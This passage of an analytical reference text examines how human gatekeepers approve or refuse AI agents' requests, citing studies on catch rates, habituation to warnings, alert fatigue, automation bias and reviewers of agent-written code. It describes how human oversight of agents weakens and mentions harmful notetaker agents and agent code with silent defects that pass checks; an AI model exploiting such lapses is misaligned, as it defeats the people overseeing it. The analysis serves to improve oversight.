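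The 59.6% also depends heavily on which requests Yan chose. Of the 34 participants, 30 approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, while only seven approved a public post saying that the user was travelling. Yan counted an action as bad if the task did not call for it, even if a participant might have welcomed it. Anthropic's planted commands were bad by a much stricter standard, and the two studies also differed in their participants, tasks and share of bad requests. The two catch rates therefore do not show that ordinary consumers are better than programmers at catching bad requests.

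Anthropic's 17% from early in a session is probably a closer comparison for meeting hosts than the 5% from later on, because hosts face far fewer requests than programmers. But the testers were judging commands rather than agents joining a meeting, so neither number is an estimate for hosts.

### Ability to judge and readiness to refuse

Gatekeepers can have a low catch rate because they cannot tell good requests from bad ones, or because they are reluctant to refuse anything. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. Sensitivity is the ability to tell good requests from bad ones. The criterion is how suspicious a request has to seem before the gatekeeper refuses it, so a gatekeeper with a lower criterion refuses more readily.

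Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain the framework with two overlapping bell curves. Applied to a gatekeeper, the curves show how suspicious requests appear. Bad requests look more suspicious on average, but some look innocent and some good requests look odd. The gatekeeper refuses everything beyond a certain point on the scale, which is the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. It can be calculated from two approval rates:

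**d′ = z(approval rate for good requests) − z(approval rate for bad requests)**

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. A gatekeeper who approves the same share of good and bad requests has a d′ of zero, whether that share is 10% or 97%.

Yan's group approved 94.1% of good requests and 40.4% of bad ones. Its d′ is therefore 1.56 − (−0.24), or about 1.8. The middle row below describes that group, and the other rows show what people with the same sensitivity would do if they were less or more ready to refuse.

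| Readiness to refuse | False refusal rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 1% | 30% |
| As in Yan's group | 6% | 60% |
| Higher | 20% | 83% |

The catch rate ranges from 30% to 83% with no change in anyone's ability to judge a request. A reminder about risk, like the one Teams shows before a host admits a bot, may make hosts more willing to refuse. But it doesn't help them tell welcome bots from unwelcome ones, so it would probably increase false refusals along with the catch rate. Raising sensitivity requires better evidence in the request.

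Anthropic did not publish how often its testers refused ordinary prompts, so the testers' sensitivity (d′) is unknown. If they refused 3% of ordinary prompts, as Claude Code users do, their d′ was about 0.8, which is poor. If they refused only one in a thousand, it was about 2.0, slightly better than that of Yan's group. In that case, the testers could recognise danger reasonably well but hardly ever acted on a suspicion.

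The decline from 17% to 5% is ambiguous for the same reason. Skinner and Giesbrecht explain that people catch fewer targets both when their sensitivity falls and when they become more reluctant to respond, but false alarms rise in the first case and fall in the second. Without knowing how often testers wrongly refused at each stage, nobody can tell which happened, and this complicates any explanation of why repeated prompts get less attention.

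Small tests also have a technical problem. If a gatekeeper refuses every bad request, the approval rate for bad requests is 0% and z is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measures how well people distinguish AI teammates from human ones, uses a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the number of responses being counted and 1 to the number of opportunities. With this correction, a host who refused all ten bad agents in a test would get a catch rate of 10.5 out of 11, or about 95%.

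### When bad requests are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and most of the evidence comes from visual search experiments, in which people look for an object in a picture. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searched displays somewhat like airport baggage scans. They missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and colleagues proposed that people who keep correctly answering "nothing there" give up each search sooner.

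In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment with 20 young adults, who looked for a tool among photographs of toys, fruit, clothing and birds. Each person completed 1,400 searches, in blocks where a tool was present 50%, 10% or 2% of the time. Unlike in the original experiment, half of the participants could press a key during the next search to reverse the answer they had just given.

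| Searches containing a tool | Tools missed, no correction possible | Tools missed, correction possible |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

The participants who could not correct their answers reproduced the original effect. Those who could missed far fewer rare tools, though they had missed 27% of them before making corrections. Fleck and Mitroff conclude that people had often seen the tool but had already pressed the "absent" key out of momentum.

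False alarms fell too, from 0.7% of the searches without a tool in the 50% block to 0.06% in the 2% block among participants who could not correct their responses. Applying the formula to these averages gives a d′ of about 3.7 at every level of prevalence. This figure is rough because there were so few false alarms, but it suggests that people had become less willing to report a tool, rather than less able to recognise one. A review of baggage screening, *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, describes the same general pattern, with both correct detections and false alarms falling as targets become rarer. It adds that people look at fewer objects in each picture, so they never look properly at some rare targets.

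The extent of the effect outside the laboratory is less certain. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports on a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, in which specialists missed 30% of cancers when the cases appeared in their normal clinical work, but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common. However, Fleck and Mitroff cite a 2003 radiology study that found no significant effect of prevalence on accuracy. They argue that a radiologist who spends 30 to 90 seconds on an image needs a correction key less than someone who answers in under three seconds. They also acknowledge later work by Wolfe's group, in which penalties for answering too fast slowed people down but miss rates stayed fairly high. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) describes the effect as stubborn and lists findings of it among radiologists, airport screeners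 and drivers.

Recent work puts more weight on attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the searches, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for more than half of the prevalence effect. People whose minds had wandered also took longer to decide that no target was there, which doesn't fit neatly with the idea that people miss rare targets because they answer too quickly.

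The experiment closest to an admission decision involved email. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) had people handle 300 emails containing sensitive personal information in a simulated clerical job. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails, and they were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Sawyer and Hancock describe a resulting "prevalence paradox", in which people become worse at noticing the remaining attacks as automatic filters remove more of them. If that holds for meetings, better bot detection could make hosts worse at catching the bots it misses, even while it reduces the total number that get in.

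People may be most likely to miss the rarest targets. In data from a mobile game about baggage screening, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The players were searching for dozens of kinds of item at once. Similarly, a host who is watching for disruptive guests and impostors might not think to look for a malicious notetaker.

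### What this means for a host

If one in every 1,000 agents that a host sees is harmful, and a new arrival has an odd feature that is ten times as common among harmful agents as among acceptable ones, the chance that this arrival is harmful is still only about 1%. Refusing it makes sense only if admitting a harmful agent would be at least about 100 times as bad as turning away an acceptable one. Admitting it may be sensible for an ordinary team meeting, but may not be for a meeting about a merger or a patient.

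A host can approve almost every request and still be exercising judgement. But hosts learn very little from experience about the agents they should refuse. A client left in the lobby will complain within minutes, while the host may never find out that an agent sent a transcript elsewhere. After a year of harmless admissions, the host has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too, and has probably had no practice at recognising a harmful one.

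Three differences limit how far the laboratory results apply to this host. Hosts don't face the long runs of repetition that let boredom and momentum build up in the experiments. They can also remove an agent after admitting it, which resembles the correction key, but they have to notice the mistake first, and by then the agent may have recorded part of the conversation. Finally, unwanted agents aren't always rare. A host in an organisation that forbids outside notetakers may meet one every week and know what to look for. The prevalence effect is a bigger concern for the occasional agent sent to do harm.

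There appears to be no published controlled study of how hosts decide whether to admit bots from a meeting lobby. The catch rate and false refusal rate of real meeting hosts are unknown. An organisation could estimate both with test agents, much as it could for Teams' bot detection, if the hosts agreed to take part without knowing when the tests would happen. The organisation's own policy would have to allow some of the test agents and forbid others. The tests would have to be infrequent, because frequent tests would make unwanted agents more common and could make hosts look more alert than they normally are.

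Reviewing past approvals is simpler, but it requires records. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, found that only 20% logged or audited what their agents did, so most could not have checked their own decisions afterwards. Such reviews are also slow when bad approvals are rare. If one approved request in a thousand was bad, a reviewer would have to read about 10,000 approvals to find ten mistakes. Planted tests need far fewer cases, but a handful is still too few for a precise estimate. If hosts refuse 10 of 20 forbidden agents, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

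## Why repeated requests stop being read

People often stop reading requests that keep arriving and never seem to matter. One explanation is habituation, in which attention fades through repetition alone. Another is that people have good reasons to stop, because the requests have proved reliable or because reading them takes more effort than it saves. A habituated host may admit a harmful agent they would have refused had they read the request, whereas a host who has correctly learned that the requests are harmless makes no mistake by skipping them.

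Most of the evidence comes from security warnings and consent dialogs unrelated to agents. One recent study covers people who review agent-written code.

### How habituation develops

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, explain the process roughly as follows:

1. A person who sees a dialog for the first time forms a memory of it.
2. When a dialog appears later, the brain automatically compares it with that memory.
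3. If the two match, the person pays less attention to the dialog and relies on the memory.
4. Each further match makes the memory more stable, so the response weakens again.
5. If the dialog stays away for a while, the memory fades and the response partly recovers. A dialog that looks different can also bring attention back.

None of these steps involves judging that the dialog is safe. Someone can get used to a warning and still believe the danger is real.

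*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) reports that activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, and fell further with later exposures. The study used functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow.

That drop could be harmless if the warning stays the same, because someone who has just read it gains little by rereading it. It becomes dangerous when the text changes but the warning looks the same. In their review of earlier research, Vance and colleagues cite an experiment in which people saw the same dialog many times in quick succession before its text changed. Only 14% immediately noticed the change.

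Vance and colleagues tested whether attention recovers between exposures by scanning 15 people and tracking their eye movements on five consecutive days. Each person saw 40 security warnings four times a day, mixed with pictures of ordinary software, and rated how serious each warning was. Half of the warnings changed between showings, with a warning symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom, while the rest always looked the same.

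The researchers counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. The average fell from 9.1 per image on the first day to about 7.4 on the fifth. Within a day, people made about 0.25 fewer fixations each time a warning reappeared, or roughly 0.8 fewer by the fourth showing. Overnight they regained about 0.4, or about half the loss, so the shortfall accumulated over the week. Attention to the varied warnings declined more slowly, although it recovered no better overnight.

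People don't normally read warnings in an MRI scanner, and looking at warnings less does not necessarily lead to worse decisions. Vance and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which 102 students used their own Android phones for three working weeks. Each day the students chose, installed and ranked three apps from an online store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested.

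The researchers told the students to reject any app that asked for one of four permissions: charging purchases to a credit card, deleting photos, recording from the microphone at any time, or selling browsing data. The students had to pass a quiz on this rule, and they knew they could lose course credit for breaking it too often. The requested permissions varied from app to app, so the students had to read each list to follow the rule.

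At the start, students rejected 87% of the risky apps. In the terms used for admission checks, this was their catch rate. After three weeks, it had fallen to 55% for students who always saw the same design and to 76% for those who saw a design that kept changing.

This happened even though students saw an average of fewer than five warnings a day, while some programmers face hundreds of prompts. Each student saw about 70 warnings in all. A host who met two notetakers every working day would see that many in about seven weeks, so infrequent requests offer only limited protection against habituation. But gaps between requests do help. The odds that a student rejected a risky app were about twice as high after a break of a day or more, although this estimate is imprecise. A host who sees one notetaker a month may never habituate much to notetaker requests in particular.

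### How it spreads to similar dialogs

A host who rarely sees a request from a notetaker still dismisses many other messages. Habituation to one thing can carry over to something new that resembles it, which psychologists call generalization. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people who get used to routine notifications also pay less attention to a security warning they haven't seen before.

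In the experiment, 600 people recruited online sorted pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. After each picture, a notification reported the person's score, and the person had to click "continue". A simulated message from the Firefox browser replaced one of these notifications, after the first picture for some participants and after the fifteenth for others, who had by then dismissed 14 notifications. The table gives approximate acceptance rates, calculated from the published odds.

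| Firefox message | Resemblance to the score notification | Accepted after 1 picture | Accepted after 15 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let a website use your location | Closest | 25% | 46% |
| Install a browser add-on | Close | 25% | 39% |
| Open a spreadsheet with macros | Slight | 13% | 8% |
| Save a program file | Slight | 3% | 3% |

People accepted the location request far more often after a series of harmless notifications, even though none of them had seen it earlier in the task. Acceptance of the add-on also rose, but the increase was barely statistically significant, and the experiment detected no change for the other two messages.

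Tiredness might also have made participants click faster and more carelessly. To check this, the researchers showed another group a picture of a yellow duck in place of the security message. These participants took about as long to respond to the duck after 15 pictures as after one, which suggests that tiredness did not cause the effect. But the four messages differed in both what they asked and how they looked, so resemblance may not explain the whole pattern. The researchers also acknowledge that participants may have learned where to click.

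A later paper with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), adds two field experiments and another brain-imaging study. It reports that making warnings look different, or require a different response, reduces the carry-over. It also argues that the carry-over can affect even people who can tell a warning from a notification.

Böhme and Köpsell (2010) found a similar pattern with consent in an earlier field experiment, *Trained to accept*. They showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool one of twelve versions of a consent dialog. The more a version resembled a software licence agreement, the more often users accepted it blindly. Polite wording and buttons that presented the choice as voluntary made users less likely to consent, although research in social psychology would suggest the opposite. Their explanation is that people generally have to accept a licence agreement before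 they can use a program, so users had learned to click through anything similar. A polite request looked less like a licence agreement, so more people noticed that they had a choice.

This experiment was large and involved real users, so it is persuasive evidence that appearance affects consent. It is weaker evidence about where the habit came from, because Böhme and Köpsell did not control how many licence agreements their users had accepted over the years. The Batman experiment partly addresses this by creating the habit in its participants, though only over a few minutes.

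Software companies design their dialogs to look alike, so a request to admit an agent may closely resemble messages that a host dismisses every day. The host could therefore pay little attention to the request, even if they have never seen a notetaker before.

### Cookie banners

Most of the consent dialogs many people now see are cookie banners, which ask whether a website may track them. Gerber, Stöver and colleagues, in *Don't accept all and continue*, observe that people rarely decide site by site. They usually accept or decline all optional tracking out of habit.

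People who have stopped reading requests sometimes decline them out of habit rather than approve them. A moderator who has spent months turning away spam bots might automatically refuse a useful agent.

The design of a cookie banner affects which answer people give. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019) reports three field experiments with 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site, in which the position of the notice and the choices it offered changed how visitors responded. *Designing Consent* (Lin, 2026) reports a field experiment with randomised banners, in which users accepted all cookies more than half of the time even when the design did not push them towards any answer. Hiding options behind extra clicks strongly affected their choices. Neither result shows how many people read the banner, because those who accept may have read it and not mind tracking, or may have skipped it to save effort.

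The European Union has considered having websites ask people for consent less often. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the EU's cookie rules, data protection laws and AI laws (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). Under one provision, Article 88b, a person could set a preference once, in a browser for example, and websites would have to respect that automatic signal instead of asking again.

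The Council of the EU, where the governments of the member states negotiate, removed the provision from its draft on 18 June 2026, according to Rijo's *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix* (2026). Dachwitz reports in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* (2026) that intensive lobbying preceded the decision. In noyb's *Open Letter* (2026), a coalition of 19 civil society organisations, businesses and academics urged the EU to "kill the cookie banner" by restoring the signals and making them binding for each company and each purpose.

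On 21 October, the Council of the EU announced that the member states had agreed on a negotiating position (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The position includes changes to the rules on third-party cookies (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, 2026), but the Council must still negotiate the final text with the European Parliament. Earlier that month, Ströbele Romero described the camps in Parliament as far apart (*EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, 2026).

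A consent signal would end the repetition by replacing many small decisions with one standing answer. People might think harder about a question they see only once, but a careless answer would then apply everywhere.

### Warnings that people do heed

Akhawe and Felt (2013) found in *Alice in Warningland* that real browser warnings do not always fail, although experiments on habituation can give the impression that they must. They collected records of more than 25 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox displayed in May and June 2013. The table shows how often users ignored each kind of warning and continued to the website.

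| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a phishing site, built to steal passwords or other details | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser cannot verify the site's security certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

For five of the six warnings, most users turned back. Earlier laboratory studies had found warnings much less effective, partly because they tested older designs and partly because the laboratory setting influenced participants. In one study, more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to continue, either because they felt safe there or because they wanted to finish the task.

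Chrome users continued past certificate warnings about twice as often as Firefox users. The two warnings looked different, but Akhawe and Felt also identify other causes. Chrome did not let users continue to certain important sites, which could account for up to 15 points of the 37-point gap. Firefox also remembered a user's decision, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Suppose a user turns back from one site and visits another nine times despite the warning. For the same two choices, Firefox would record one continuation out of two warnings, or 50%, and Chrome would record nine out of ten, or 90%.

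Google later redesigned Chrome's certificate warning, and the share of users who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%. Users may therefore ignore a warning because it is poorly designed as well as because they are inattentive.

The browser records also show signs of habituation. The most common certificate error in Chrome was an untrusted issuer, meaning the browser does not recognise the organisation vouching for the site. It made up 56% of certificate warnings, and users continued past it 81.8% of the time. Expired certificates made up 17.6%, and users continued 57.4% of the time. Users who continued also did so faster for the more common error, about half of them within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for an expired certificate.

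Akhawe and Felt interpret this as warning fatigue, but it is only a correlation. Users may have good reason to ignore the common errors.

### Reviewers of code written by agents

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar decline in people who review coding agents' pull requests, which are proposed changes to a code repository. A reviewer can approve the changes, ask for revisions, or comment without a verdict. These reviewers were judging an agent's work, not deciding whether to let the agent in, but a public repository is still a shared space, and the same people made the decision many times.

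The data come from GitHub repositories over about seven months of 2025. Yu and colleagues selected 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews. They divided each person's reviews into ten stages, from earliest to latest. The comment-only row is calculated by subtraction.

| | First stage | Last stage |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
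| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Commented only | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

As reviewers approved more, they also left 22% fewer inline comments, which are attached to particular lines of code. When Yu and colleagues compared the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, they found that 52% of reviewers had become more approving, 28% had become less approving, and the rest had not changed. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier halves to 36.8% in the later halves, a smaller increase than between the first and last stages.

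Even at the end, most reviews did not result in approval. Claude Code users approve permission prompts at a far higher rate, but the two rates measure different things. A reviewer can comment several times on a pull request before approving it, while a permission prompt needs an answer before the agent can continue.

#### Why a longer wait is not a closer reading

The median time between opening a pull request and submitting a review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half to 13.5 hours in the later half. This increase does not rule out that reviewers had become less careful, because most of that time may pass before they open the code.

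Suppose a reviewer first looks at a pull request after three and a half hours and reads it for 24 minutes. Months later, the same reviewer has a backlog, gets to a similar request after 13 hours and 20 minutes, and reads it for ten minutes. The recorded time, which includes the wait, rises from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, while the reading time falls by more than half. Yu and colleagues suggest that backlogs, a lower priority for routine requests or changes in when agents submitted their work could explain the longer waits. They infer from the shorter comments that reviewers probably spent less time inspecting code, but nobody measured reading time.

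Records from a meeting lobby have the same limitation. If a host admits a notetaker after a ten-minute wait, the notetaker may have arrived ten minutes before the host.

#### The comparison with human-written code

General leniency among reviewers does not explain the rise in approval of agents' pull requests, because approval of human-written code fell over the same period. Yu and colleagues checked this by collecting 11,415 reviews of pull requests written by people in the same repositories. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' pull requests and 37.8% of people's. By June, they approved agents' work about ten percentage points more often than people's. The comparison covers each group of reviews as a whole and does not track how individual reviewers treated the two kinds of code.

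However, the comparison cannot show that reviewers had stopped reading. If the agents had improved while human contributors had not, approval would also have risen for agents alone. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality, and they acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if the code had improved.

Reviewers may comment less because they are inspecting code less carefully or because the code has fewer faults, so a drop in comments doesn't show which has happened. Yu and colleagues argue that a reviewer who had merely come to trust agents would keep inspecting their code just as thoroughly, and they point out that the people whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But a careful reviewer given better code would also approve more of it and comment less.

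A separate analysis of experience and calendar date provides the most useful evidence against this explanation. If better agents had caused the trend, approval should have risen with the date, even among people who had reviewed little agent code. Averaged across reviewers, approval rose with the number of agent pull requests a person had already reviewed, while the date made little difference. But the two effects are hard to separate, because experience and date rise together for any one person and many reviewers had fewer than 20 reviews. Some reviewers may also assign the agents their tasks. If so, they could have learned with experience to give better instructions, which would have improved the code.

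Defects found later could help settle the question. If reviewers had become careless, the code they approved in their last stage should contain more defects than the code they approved in their first. If they had correctly adjusted to better agents, the later code should contain no more defects, despite the higher approval rate.

### Good reasons not to read

The idea that people have good reason not to read warnings is older than AI agents. In 2009, the security researcher Cormac Herley argued in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* that users who reject security advice are behaving rationally, because following it takes effort every day, while the attacks it prevents are rare and often do them little harm.

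The argument can be written as a condition. Let p be the share of requests that are bad, r the chance that reading a bad request changes the answer from yes to no, L the loss from approving a bad request, and c the cost of reading one request. Reading is worthwhile when:

**p × r × L > c**

Suppose one request in a thousand is bad, reading changes the answer for half of the bad ones, and each request takes 20 seconds to read. Reading 2,000 requests then takes about 11 hours and prevents one bad approval. If that approval would hurt the gatekeeper less than losing 11 hours would, the gatekeeper is better off not reading.

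Someone can decline to read for Herley's reasons without having learned to trust the requester. Trusting an agent means concluding that p is low, but this person may think that p is fairly high and the loss is small, or that reading wouldn't help them tell good requests from bad.

Three findings from the warning studies fit habituation better than either of these explanations:

- Attention and refusals partly recovered after a break. A night without warnings gives nobody new evidence that warnings are more accurate or more important than they seemed the day before.
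- Students who saw a changing design were still rejecting 76% of risky apps after three weeks, against 55% for the fixed design. A new colour or animation told them nothing about the app.
- Dismissing score notifications made people more likely to share their location. A record of harmless messages about Batman pictures is no reason to trust a website with that information.

One objection to the phone experiment is that no student was harmed by installing a risky app, so students may have learned that the warnings were empty. Vance and colleagues reply that this was true in both groups, yet the varied design kept the catch rate higher. That answers the objection to the 21-point difference between the groups, but it doesn't explain why the catch rate also fell by 11 points in the group with the varied design. Some students in that group may well have concluded that the warnings didn't matter.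 In a survey at the end, students rated their concern about the risky permissions at an average of 6 on a seven-point scale, which suggests that most still took the risks seriously.

In a 2009 laboratory study by Sunshine and colleagues, which Akhawe and Felt describe, participants continued past certificate warnings almost as often on their own bank's website as on a university library's. Depending on the browser, between 55% and 90% continued to the bank and between 60% and 100% to the library, and the difference was never more than ten percentage points. People who weigh costs and benefits should also read more carefully at the bank, because an intercepted bank login is much worse than an intercepted library search. Some participants probably felt safe because they were in a laboratory, which would have made the two sites seem more alike.

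The browser records are the best evidence for the rational explanation. Warnings about malicious software and phishing were almost always correct, and most users obeyed them. Certificate warnings were often false alarms. Earlier research had found that a fifth of the thousand most popular secure sites triggered one because of a configuration mistake. Users ignored certificate warnings more than any other kind, as we would expect if they had learned which warnings to believe. Yet Akhawe and Felt suggest that frequent false warnings could train people to click through all warnings without considering the context. People could start ignoring a warning for a good reason and continue out of habit when that reason no longer applied.

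None of these tests is possible for the code reviewers, because Yu and colleagues did not vary how pull requests looked, examine what happened after a break, or record how much harm a faulty change could do. The rise in approval could come from habituation, justified trust, growing workloads or some mixture.

Declining to read requests may be bad for everyone else even when it is rational for the gatekeeper. Suppose that admitting a harmful notetaker does as much harm as wasting three hours for each of the ten people in a meeting, including the host. With the same figures as before, the host has to read for 11 hours to prevent one such admission. Reading isn't worthwhile for the host, who saves only three hours, but it is for the group, which saves 30.

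## Workload, deference and approval as a formality

Gatekeepers can approve bad requests for reasons other than habituation. They may have too many requests for the time available, defer to a machine or a colleague, or work somewhere that expects approval. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents in drug development, lists workload, automation bias, incomplete information and badly placed approval steps as separate weaknesses of human review. It treats human review as a control that itself needs testing.

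These causes require different changes. More time helps a rushed host, but not one whose manager expects them to admit every client's notetaker.

### Too many requests for the time available

Much of the evidence on workload comes from medicine. When a doctor enters a prescription, the ordering software may display an alert about an allergy or a clash with another drug. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. Overriding it resembles ignoring a warning and approving an AI agent's request to enter a shared space, because in both cases a busy person clicks past a message to get on with a task.

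Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that clinicians at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts. The software produced 323 alerts for every 100 medications ordered for inpatients. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that override rates can exceed 90%, and warns that false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians miss important alerts.

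#### Justified overrides

An override rate has the same ambiguity as an approval rate. The most common reasons clinicians gave for overriding were that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before, and either can be a good reason. Experts who reviewed the overrides judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate, depending on the study.

One study in the review, by Nanji and colleagues, shows how little can be learned from the override rate. Clinicians overrode three types of alert at almost the same rate, but reviewers' verdicts on those overrides differed greatly between types. The last column is calculated from the other two.

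| Subject of the alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77.4% | 92% | about 6 |
| Patient's age | 79.0% | 39% | about 48 |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | about 69 |

A hospital could probably remove most of the allergy alerts, but most of the overridden kidney alerts deserved attention. If it looked only at the override rates, it would see three equally serious problems.

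The studies are hard to compare because each developed its own criteria for judging whether an override was appropriate. For drug interactions, the share of overrides judged appropriate ranges from 0% to 95%. Some of that gap may come from different standards rather than different doctors.

Clinicians who often override alerts can still have good reasons most of the time. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts by the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates in a group of primary care practices. Reviewers considered 68.2% of the overrides appropriate. The rest exposed patients to serious risks, such as heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure.

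Override rates also vary with the alert. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts about patients whose genes affect how they break down certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode only 37% of 2,361 such alerts between 2020 and 2024, and the rate changed little over the period. The published counts imply that they overrode about 60% of the alerts for patients who had taken these painkillers before, but about 4% of the rest. Clinicians who dismissed every alert would not produce that difference. It doesn't prove that they read every alert, though, because alerts about a familiar prescription are also more likely to be repeats.

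#### Total workload or repeated alerts

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for why clinicians ignore alerts. One is overload, or having too much information to sort through. The other is desensitisation, which is close to what this reference calls habituation. The researchers used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City, covering about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 drug alerts.

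Clinicians who saw more patients in a year were no more likely to ignore reminders. What mattered was how many reminders they received at each visit and how many of those were repeats:

- Each additional reminder per visit went with a 30% lower likelihood of accepting any of them.
- Each rise of five percentage points in the share of repeats, meaning reminders the same clinician had already received about the same patient that year, went with a 10% lower likelihood.

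The drug alerts showed a similar but weaker pattern, partly because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, so the acceptance rate had little room to fall.

These results don't show that time pressure is harmless. Ancker and colleagues measured workload by annual counts of patients and visits, and they acknowledge that they had no information about time pressure or interruptions. A part-time doctor with ten-minute appointments would have a low count and still be rushed all day.

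When clinicians had overridden a reminder the first time, they overrode 87.9% of later repeats, compared with 51.9% when they had accepted the first one. Those who kept overriding may have stopped reading the reminders, or they may have made up their minds about that patient and seen no reason to reconsider.

To test for desensitisation, Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of them, a flu vaccination reminder, probably because the flu season ended. Six reminders are too few to rule desensitisation out. An earlier study they cite, by Embi and Leonard, found that the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

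The timing of requests can matter as much as their number. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another reason. A meeting host is in much the same position when a notetaker's request arrives just as the call begins.

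#### A capacity calculation

However conscientious gatekeepers are, they can examine only as many requests as their time allows. The largest share they can examine, up to 100%, is:

**largest share examined = minutes available ÷ (number of requests × minutes per real check)**

In an invented example, the administrator of a large online community receives 60 requests a day to add agents. A real check takes five minutes, because the administrator has to find out who runs the agent, what it will collect and whether any member wants it. Checking every request would take 300 minutes, but the administrator has only 90, which is enough for 18 requests, or 30%. The other rows are also invented.

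| | Requests per day | Minutes per check | Minutes available | Largest share examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 5 | 90 | 30% |
| Twice as many requests | 120 | 5 | 90 | 15% |
| Twice as much time | 60 | 5 | 180 | 60% |
| Quicker check | 60 | 2 | 90 | 75% |

Suppose a five-minute check catches 80% of bad requests, and the administrator checks 18 requests at random and approves the other 42 unread. The overall catch rate is 30% × 80%, or 24%. The quicker check covers 45 requests, but if it catches only 30% of the bad ones, the overall rate is 22.5%. Refusing the 42 unread requests instead of approving them would raise the catch rate to 94%, but would also turn away at least 70% of the acceptable agents.

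The number of requests a host receives in a day may not show whether the host has enough time to decide on each one. A host who receives only one request all day still cannot check it in time if messaging a colleague and getting a reply takes three minutes and the notetaker leaves after 90 seconds without an answer.

### Deference to a machine or a colleague

Someone with enough time may still accept a recommendation instead of forming their own judgement. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on this in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), much of it about pilots and other operators of complex equipment. They describe two kinds of error caused by automation bias. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not point it out. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation, even when other available information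 contradicts it.

A host could make either error in a meeting lobby. Admitting an undetected bot because Teams did not label it as suspicious would be an omission error. Refusing a client because the software mistook the client for a bot would be a commission error.

Parasuraman and Manzey trace these errors largely to attention. People with several things to do pay less attention to whatever the machine seems to be handling, so deference and heavy workload often occur together. Their review found automation bias in experts and novices, and in teams and individuals. Training and instructions did not reliably prevent it.

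#### Supervising a coding agent

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, ran a controlled experiment on how people supervise an AI agent. The 36 participants each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent, so they were judging its finished work, not admitting an agent or approving its individual actions. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the checks.

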